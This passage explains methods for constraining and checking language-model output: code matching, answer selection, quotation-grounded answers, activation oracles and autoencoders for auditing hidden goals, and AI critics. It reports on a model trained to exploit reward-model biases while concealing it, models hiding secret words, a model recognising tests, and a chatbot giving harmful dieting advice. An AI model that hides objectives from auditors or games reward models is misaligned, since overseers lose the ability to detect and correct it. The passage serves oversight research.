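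Catching an invalid code doesn't correct it, however. The valid code closest to I50.815 is I50.814, which means right heart failure due to left heart failure, and the note doesn't mention that. The program should therefore match the model's written description, not the number.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial patient records, uses a careful version of this method to link diagnoses to SNOMED CT. Each step handles only the names that the previous steps left unmatched:

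1. The program looks for an exact match with an official name or synonym.
2. If the diagnosis has an ICD code, the program follows an official table from that code to SNOMED CT.
3. It accepts a name that is spelled almost identically, with a similarity of at least 0.95.
4. It turns the name into a vector, finds the SNOMED CT concept with the most similar vector, and accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.70.

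A name that fails all four steps gets no code. A program that always took the nearest entry would assign every invented disease the code of a real one.

Matching has an advantage over constrained decoding because it lets the model finish its sentence. In the earlier example, a mask turned "Chronic right heart failure with acute decompensation" into "Chronic right heart failure", because the longer wording wasn't on the list. A good matching program would process the whole phrase and link it to "Acute on chronic right heart failure". A poor one that compares strings of letters might still pick "Chronic right heart failure", because the phrase begins with those words.

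*OAEI-LLM-T* (2025), a dataset of mistakes that language models make when they match terms between two catalogues, sorts wrong matches into types, such as terms that are broader than the correct one, narrower than it, or unrelated to it. Matching "acute on chronic right heart failure" to "right heart failure, unspecified" would be too broad, and the output would not show that a detail had been lost.

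A fabricated diagnosis still gets through if its name is on the list. If the model writes "end stage heart failure" for a patient who doesn't have it, the program finds an exact match and returns the code I50.84.

**Learn-Babble-Prune.** Matching can also work on whole statements. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, and How to Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that models hallucinate because nothing restricts them to claims for which they have evidence. Ordinary training text doesn't identify which sentences are true, so the model can't take truth into account when it writes. Bouyamourn's remedy is evidential closure, which requires every output to mean the same as a claim in a validated set of claims backed by evidence. The procedure, Learn-Babble-Prune, lets the model choose its own wording and rejects any output that doesn't meet this requirement.

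If the validated set contains "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day", the system could accept "Her daily dose of warfarin is 5 mg" and reject "She takes 10 mg". Answers can then be worded freely, but they are still limited to the meanings in the set. A strict system would discard a sound conclusion drawn from two validated claims, because it isn't synonymous with either of them. The system would also let through errors in the validated set and sentences it wrongly accepts as synonyms, such as one that changes "mild" heart failure to "moderate", which many similarity measures rate as close in meaning.

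### Sampling several answers and selecting one

When there is no list, the model can make one by answering the same question several times. The accuracy identity applies to these candidates too. Suppose the model gives five answers, each correct with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All five are wrong with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the list includes a correct answer 83% of the time. If a selector then picks a correct answer in 70% of those cases, overall accuracy is 0.83 × 0.70, or 58%, compared with 30% for a single answer.

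*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between the 83% and the 58%. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for reporting coverage, selection accuracy and final accuracy separately.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a model's answers to the same question are independent. Some questions are harder for a model than others, so its answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half. A single answer is still correct 30% of the time on average, but five answers now include a correct one for only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49%, of questions, and the same selector brings accuracy to 35%. If the model always gets the same 30% of questions right and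 the rest wrong, extra samples do not improve accuracy at all.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this holds generally. Let θ be the model's success rate on a question, which varies between questions, and s its average. With n samples,

coverage = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The inequality holds because (1 − θ)ⁿ curves upwards. Questions with a very low θ raise the average chance of total failure by more than questions with a high θ reduce it. With two or more samples, the two sides are equal only if θ is the same for every question.

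A model can also repeat the same error across samples, which harms selection. The simplest selector returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers otherwise. With enough samples, the right answer is almost certain to appear, but the vote is almost certain to go to the wrong one. Bay and Yearick conclude that a vote settles within a few dozen samples, and that on such questions more samples only make the wrong result look more certain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports such a gap for Llama 3 8B on a set of mathematics problems, where coverage reached 98% but voting accuracy stayed near 43%.

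A verifier (a program or model that judges each answer) can do better than a vote if it is accurate enough. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how accurate it has to be. A small model answered 512 grade-school math questions 32 times each, and the researchers reversed a random share of a correct verifier's judgments.

| How the answer was selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
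| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| Verifier, no judgments reversed | 77.2% |
| Verifier, 10% reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier, 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier, 50% reversed | 21.1% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time thus lost more than half of the possible gain over a vote, and more than two fifths of the possible gain over no selection, because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. If three of 32 answers are right, such a verifier accepts about 2.7 of them and about 2.9 of the 29 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is wrong about half the time. A selector that is right 70% of the time with five samples therefore may not do as well with 32.

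Real verifiers' mistakes aren't random, either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated judgments of the same answer are correlated and that different models share blind spots, so asking a verifier twice or adding samples from a second model may help less than expected. Still, better selectors exist for some tasks. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained selector cut the error of a vote from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. Those figures cover only puzzles whose samples included both right and wrong answers.

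This design can let through any fabrication, because the model wrote all the candidates. An invented fact that appears in most of the samples will win the vote. For diagnosis codes, a lookup can at least remove nonexistent codes before the selection.

### Answers made of quotations

Copying text from a source rules out invented sentences, and a program can confirm that each quotation is exact, but the quotations can still mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to check 1,600 summaries that 16 older systems had assembled from passages in 100 news articles. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

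One article described an Indian army expedition to collect rubbish on Mount Everest and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the top. A summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that they died while cleaning. False links like this were rare. About 1% of summaries had a misleading connection between passages, and about 4% had a word such as "that" or "he" pointing to the wrong thing. More often, such a word had nothing clear to refer to (15.4%), or the summary began a thought without the context it needed (10.7%). Another 4.9% misled readers in other ways, for instance by selecting passages one-sidedly.

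Newer systems answer questions instead of summarizing, which makes relevance the harder problem. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built one that answers questions about language-technology research using only passages copied from papers. They tested its passage selection on 100 query-text pairs. The best model, a small one trained for the task, reached a word-level F1 of 53.6. Human annotators had marked about 65% of the words it selected, and it found 45% of all the words they had marked.

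In 53 of the 100 pairs, the text was irrelevant and the right response was to quote nothing. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer quotations, declined to quote only 35 times, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant texts. One query was about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. The search returned a section with many dataset sizes but nothing about downsampling, and several models quoted real numbers from it that didn't answer the query. The test is small, and the researchers marked the passages themselves, but it shows that "hallucination-free question answering", as the paper's subtitle puts it, can still include quotations that don't answer the question.

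A looser design lets the model write its own sentences and attach a quotation to each. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four clinical guidelines. A program checked whether each quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. The table gives percentages of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a further search found full support in the sections the model had read.

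| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention 12 weeks. Most failures were additions like this one, and quotations very rarely contradicted the claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each sentence had more details to support, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 at every sentence length.

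The last column suggests that most of the unsupported details came from the guidelines and that the models quoted too little. This is a milder fault than inventing details, but a reader can't tell the two apart without opening the source. Telling the models to support every point helped most of them but did not close the gap. The conditions were also favorable, because Zhang and colleagues generated the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answers.

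Even a quotation that fully supports a claim may not be where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes how a model can answer from memory and then look for a matching passage. A reader can still use the passage to check the claim, but the match is not evidence that the model consulted the source before answering.

### Approved replies with free text around them

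A chatbot can send replies that experts have approved and write its own only when none of those fits. The approved part is as safe as the replies themselves, provided the chatbot picks the right one. The freely written part can contain any kind of fabrication, and it handles the messages that the experts didn't foresee.

The chatbot Tessa shows how much can depend on that second part. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version they tested could send only a limited number of prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this approach because AI wasn't ready for these patients, and that the program was designed so that it "couldn't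 go off the rails".

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, changed the chatbot in 2022. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said a systems upgrade had added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies. In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa, Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

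NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, also reported the shutdown. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

Tessa's dieting advice was ordinary and contained nothing made up, but it was dangerous because of who was asking. Neither a lookup nor a check against a general health source would necessarily have stopped it. The researchers' tests couldn't have caught it either, because the program they tested had no way to write such a reply. A designer who adds free text to a closed system has to test the result as a new system. Where a bad reply could do serious harm, it is safer to pass unforeseen messages to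 a person.

Prewritten replies can still be unsafe. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organization, complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said the text came from the script, not from generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team had written it. Michigan Public doesn't establish who did, so it is unclear whether anyone with expertise in eating disorders had approved it in advance.

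## Reading a model's hidden knowledge with free and closed questions

Auditors of AI systems also have to choose between free and fixed answers. An auditor may want to find out what a model has learned but doesn't reveal, such as a hidden goal. Asking the model directly is unreliable, because the training that gave it the goal may also have taught it to deny having one. The auditor can instead examine the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute while it processes text. Some recent tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, but these tools are themselves language models and can make things up.

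### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build the oracle from a copy of the target, the model being inspected.

1. The auditor runs the target on a prompt and records its activations at one layer, which gives one vector per token.
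2. A program writes a separate prompt for the oracle, containing the layer's number, a placeholder for each vector, and a question such as "What is the secret word?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's vectors to the oracle's own vectors at the placeholders.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

If r is the oracle's vector at a placeholder, h is the target's vector, and |r| and |h| are their lengths, the program replaces r with

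r + |r| × h / |h|

The target therefore supplies only a direction. If r has length 5 and h has length 200, the program shrinks h to length 5 before adding it.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. In most of them, it must give the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Others are questions about the instructions the target received, or yes/no questions such as whether a film review is positive. None of the activations come from a model with a secret, so the oracle has to go beyond its training to find secrets.

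To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used models that play the party game Taboo. Each model had learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It made many wrong guesses, and the researchers warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

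### Vague and invented answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles on tasks closer to real oversight and found them of little use. They asked the oracles what a model was uncertain about while it solved problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and a language model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would apply to almost any calculation.

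The oracle's more specific answers were often made up. When the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the target was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answers included fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

A correct answer isn't always good evidence either. In most of its training examples, the oracle has to name nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. The auditor could then have read the text instead. The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it whether Chinese models were hiding information about three censored topics, it detected censorship in five of nine attempts with the models' activations and in seven of nine without them.

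They also designed tasks in which nearby text wouldn't help, and the oracle did badly on them. In one, the target model received either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, and the oracle received activations from identical words in both cases. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact.

The oracle did better on a multiple-choice test. Jakkli and colleagues gave it four descriptions of what was happening at points where the target changed direction in its reasoning, such as being undecided between two conflicting results. The oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point, often little more than "Wait".

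This test had only 15 questions, so the difference comes to about three answers. The 95% confidence interval for the oracle's score runs from roughly 42% to 85%, which includes the other model's 47%. A language model wrote the options, and 47% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the options may have given away some of the answers. The result was a reason to run a larger test.

### Twenty secret words

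In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran an experiment on 20 Taboo models, each with a different secret word. They combined each target model with 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and three wordings of the question to the oracle, giving 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 samples per method. They repeated this with four oracles based on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

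The task has an exact answer, and the oracle can't get it from the text, because the target never writes the word. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time.

In free generation, the oracle wrote an answer, and the program took whichever of the 20 words appeared first in it. In forced choice, the program scored all 20 words and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. The table also shows how often the right word appeared at least once when the oracle answered the same question 20 times. All figures are percentages.

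| Oracle | Free answer correct | Correct word in any of 20 free answers | Forced choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 56 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 36 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7 | 44 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3 | 54 | 55.0 |

Forced choice was more accurate with every oracle, and it more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest. Lucky guesses explain little of this gain, because with 20 options, correcting for guessing lowers the forced-choice scores by only about two percentage points.

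At least 98% of the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Forced choice gave the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described, in which generic words take probability away from the secret one.

Even sampling 20 free answers would not have closed the gap. The middle column shows the highest accuracy that any method of selecting from those answers could have reached, and forced choice exceeded it with all four oracles, though only barely with Gemma-3-27B.

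Accuracy varied widely between words. Qwen3-8B's most common answer out of 20 attempts was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". Because of this variation, and because the test used only 20 words, a different set could change the exact percentages considerably. The advantage of forced choice in ranking answers by confidence is more secure, since it held in nearly all of 1,000 random resamplings of the words.

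### Does the oracle's confidence mean anything?

An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence, using two statistics.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence matches accuracy. The program sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

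ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. The Gemma-2-9B oracle output a confidence of 100% for essentially every answer but was right 21.7% of the time. Nearly all its answers fall into one bin with a gap of 1 − 0.217, so its ECE is 0.783.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Both ECE and AUROC are necessary, because an oracle that always reported 21.7% confidence would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

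Each cell in the table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes, 0 to 100 | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Probability of the free answer | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
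| Agreement among 20 free answers | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Probability under forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

The written number did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3.6-27B even tended to give higher numbers to its wrong answers, which is why its AUROC is below 0.5. Torrielli and colleagues suspect this is because chat models usually express high confidence whether or not they are right.

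A closed version of the same question worked better. The program asked the oracle to rate its confidence on a five-label scale, from "very low" to "very high", and read the probability of each label. The most probable label was almost always "very high", so a written answer would again have been uninformative. But the probability of that label tended to be higher when the answer was right.

Forced choice had the highest AUROC with every oracle. If an auditor kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least nine in ten would be right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) wasn't always the lowest, but stayed between 0.078 and 0.131 without any labelled examples.

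### What the list assumes

These results are strong, but the test conditions were favorable. The true word was always on the list, every answer was a single word, and most of the wrong options, such as "salt" and "chair", were barely related to the right one. The hypotheses in a real audit would be harder to tell apart. For example, a model that flatters its users may behave the same way in most conversations as one that tailors its answers to score well with the program that grades them.

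Torrielli and colleagues report no test in which the true word is missing from the list. One appendix repeats the experiment with two, five and ten secret words but gives no forced-choice results. If the secret word were "river", which is not on the list, the program would still return one of the 20 listed words, perhaps "wave". That word's probability might be low enough to warn the auditor, but Munot's tests give reason to doubt this, because the decision models stayed confident when every correct choice was missing.

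The test would be easy to add. For each of the 6,000 samples, the program could drop the true word, rescale the other 19 probabilities, and record the highest. A second test could use ordinary models with no secret, since forced choice would assign a secret word to those too. If confidence stayed high in either test, the AUROC figures above would be weak evidence of how the method performs in an audit.

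Looking at the probabilities before rescaling may not solve the problem. A low total can mean that no option fits, but an oracle that tends to write "secret" can give all 20 words a low probability even when the right one is among them.

More fundamentally, an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. They recommend ranking the free answers by confidence and checking the highest-ranked by hand. Ranking by either the answer's probability or the agreement among samples requires no labelled examples and gives AUROCs of 0.666 to 0.905.

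### Agreement and better training

An auditor can make free answers much more reliable by asking each question several times and keeping only answers that agree, but this discards most of them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) asked its oracle for each secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without this filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

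Agreement between answers also depends on how randomly the program samples. When Torrielli and colleagues reduced the randomness, the Gemma-2-9B oracle repeated itself and its ECE rose from 0.177 to 0.613. They could choose a good setting using five secret words they already knew, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such examples. Agreement probably also works less well as a filter for whole sentences than for single words. Ten vague answers saying that the model is "uncertain about its calculations" would agree perfectly and pass.

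Bauer and colleagues also tried to make the oracle's answers more specific through training. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. This discourages the oracle from just reconstructing nearby text. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, these questions raised the score on their collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They report that the oracle still hallucinates frequently.

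*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training an oracle on a suspect model's own activations can also make the oracle worse at finding a particular secret. The table shows the results for models trained only on the word game and taught to give helpful hints.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
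| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's internal activity even when the oracle didn't write it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23, the word's probability partly recovered.

Forced choice wouldn't necessarily avoid this blind spot, because the word's probability fell too. Bersia and Gaintseva also tested models hiding both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a model hiding only one of these words gave the other a much higher probability. A forced choice between the two would therefore have consistently missed the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read. An auditor should at least compare the results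 with those of an oracle trained on the original model.

### Explanations without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the target. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average of

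|h − reconstruction from the text|²

Training the system doesn't require knowing what an activation means, because each reconstruction is compared with the original activation. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The explanations also contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations against the text that the target was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might have the right subject but include a source that the passage doesn't mention. General themes were correct more often than details, and claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the model's own reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

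Not needing a question proved to be an advantage when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. An auditor using an activation oracle would first have had to think of asking whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

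Even then, a "yes" would have been weaker evidence, because a question about Russian gives the oracle a plausible answer to repeat, whereas the verbalizer had no such hint. Every closed question in an audit has this weakness, since its options reveal what the auditor suspects.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering in another way. One model reconstructs the text behind an activation without seeing a question, and a second model answers questions from that reconstruction alone. The auditor can inspect the reconstruction before trusting an answer. On questions about the text's general meaning, the system scored 0.593 for one Llama model, compared with 0.380 for an activation oracle. But it recovers passages of up to 64 tokens that the model has just read, which is a different task from finding a goal that the model learned in training.

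### An audit with an unknown target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their autoencoder in an audit where the auditor had no list of possible answers. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was exploiting them.

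The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the target and use tools. To succeed, it had to find the target's odd habits and show that the target had learned about these biases as known flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

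This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The autoencoder mainly helped the agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Success also depended on the layer, since the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer included individual biases but no mention of reward models.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained traces of the documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights and not from the activation. An auditor who only wants to find the secret can mostly ignore this, but it makes it harder to tell whether the target was using that information at a particular moment.

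The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor who explains only some of the tokens may miss important evidence.

### Free text first, closed questions afterwards

An auditor can use free text to find possible explanations and closed questions to test them. A practical version would go as follows:

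1. Collect free explanations from many prompts and tokens, and note the themes that recur.
2. Turn each theme into a precise claim, and write down rival explanations and "none of these".
3. Put the closed question to an activation oracle, using activations from new prompts.
4. Ask the same question without activations, and again with activations from a model that lacks the suspected trait.
5. Check any claim that survives against the model's behavior or its training data.

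For the target model that added chocolate to recipes, the options might be that it predicts a reward model will prefer chocolate, that it predicts users will like it, that it was trained on many chocolate recipes, or none of these. Step 3 needs new prompts because the claim came from the old ones, which would tend to confirm it.

The controls in step 4 show how much of the answer comes from the question and the oracle's own knowledge. If the oracle gives "yes" a probability of 70% for the suspect and 68% for an ordinary model, the 70% is almost no evidence about the suspect. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the workshop version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends a test without activations as a standard check.

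The auditor should compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than read the oracle's written answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model had adapted its answer to please the user, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. They argue that the tendency to answer "No" largely explains the poor results that Jakkli and colleagues reported on a similar task. They may be right, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60.

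A "no" to a closed question doesn't rule a claim out. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, and the models answered open questions about them correctly more than 80% of the time. When the questions were reworded as yes/no questions, accuracy fell almost to chance. The researchers questioned the models themselves, not an oracle, but the results show that a model can produce a fact that it fails to confirm, the reverse of what Davidson and colleagues found. Important claims are therefore worth testing in several formats.

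False alarms can also outnumber real findings. As an invented example, suppose free-text answers yield 40 claims, two of them true, and the closed test accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. On average it would accept 1.6 true claims and 3.8 false ones, so only about 30% of the accepted claims would be true. The final check against behavior or training data separates the true claims from the false ones.

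Parts of this procedure already exist. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used a tool for reading activations to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, then checked the hypothesis and confirmed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a fixed question to measure signs that a model recognized a test without saying so. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and had a language model judge whether each one referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognizing a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, according to Anthropic. The rate generally fell when the researchers rewrote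 test prompts to look more realistic, which suggests that the measure tracks something real. But they caution that the percentages aren't calibrated, partly because they chose arbitrarily to count a transcript if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test.

None of these studies compares the whole procedure with free text alone, so we don't know how much the closed questions would add. But the accuracy identity implies that if free text suggests the true objective in 20% of audits, even perfect closed questions can't raise the success rate above 20%.

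Repeating the audit would give the agent more chances to propose the right objective in free text. An agent that succeeds 13% of the time would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Most of the ten reports would still be wrong, and closed questions could help the auditor choose between them. But the 13% comes from a single target with an artificial secret, and repeating the audit would not help if the tools' output never described the model's objective.

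## Fixed verdicts from AI judges and safety classifiers

Most oversight of AI systems checks what a model writes, not its activations. People can't read millions of answers, so companies have other models, called AI judges, check them. A judge can return a fixed verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", A or B, or a score. It can also write a critique that explains what is wrong. A program can count verdicts and act on them at once, but people can't learn what to fix from a bare "unsafe". They can learn that from a critique, but because a critique is free text, the judge may describe an error that doesn't exist.

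### Critics that find bugs and invent them

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, named CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Each critique quotes passages of the code and comments on them. To obtain known errors, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Raters who did not know who had written each critique then recorded whether it mentioned the inserted bug and whether it invented any problems.

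Giving raters a description of the bug partly turned an open-ended question into a closed one. "Does the critique mention this bug?" is easier to answer than "Is this a good critique?", and raters agreed with each other more when they had the description.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But the models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When human reviewers edited CriticGPT's drafts, the edited reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer nonexistent ones.

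A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. The program repeatedly made the model start a new quotation from the code, which forced it to comment on something. It collected 28 critiques this way and returned the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages

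With a larger bonus, critiques miss fewer problems but include more invented ones. Forcing the model to add another quotation is like making it choose from a list without "none of these", because it has to raise another problem even when none is left. The predicted rating must then be used to filter out the bad comments.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem.

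OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It can read a project's other files and run the code, which helped it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. The team deliberately let it miss some bugs to keep false alarms down, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments with a high value of

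P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose that checking a reviewer's comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the bug it reports would later waste 60 minutes, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance (15/70) of being correct. If missing the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75% (15/20). A reviewer therefore needs a different threshold for each level of severity.

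In practice, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share of correct comments may differ, since a programmer can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with a small token budget, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. The test included only known bugs, so it couldn't credit the reviewer for finding new ones.

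OpenAI uses more sensitive automated checks when training its coding models, because a false alarm there doesn't interrupt anyone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker would probably do badly both in training and in settings where false alarms interrupt people.

### Reasoning before the verdict

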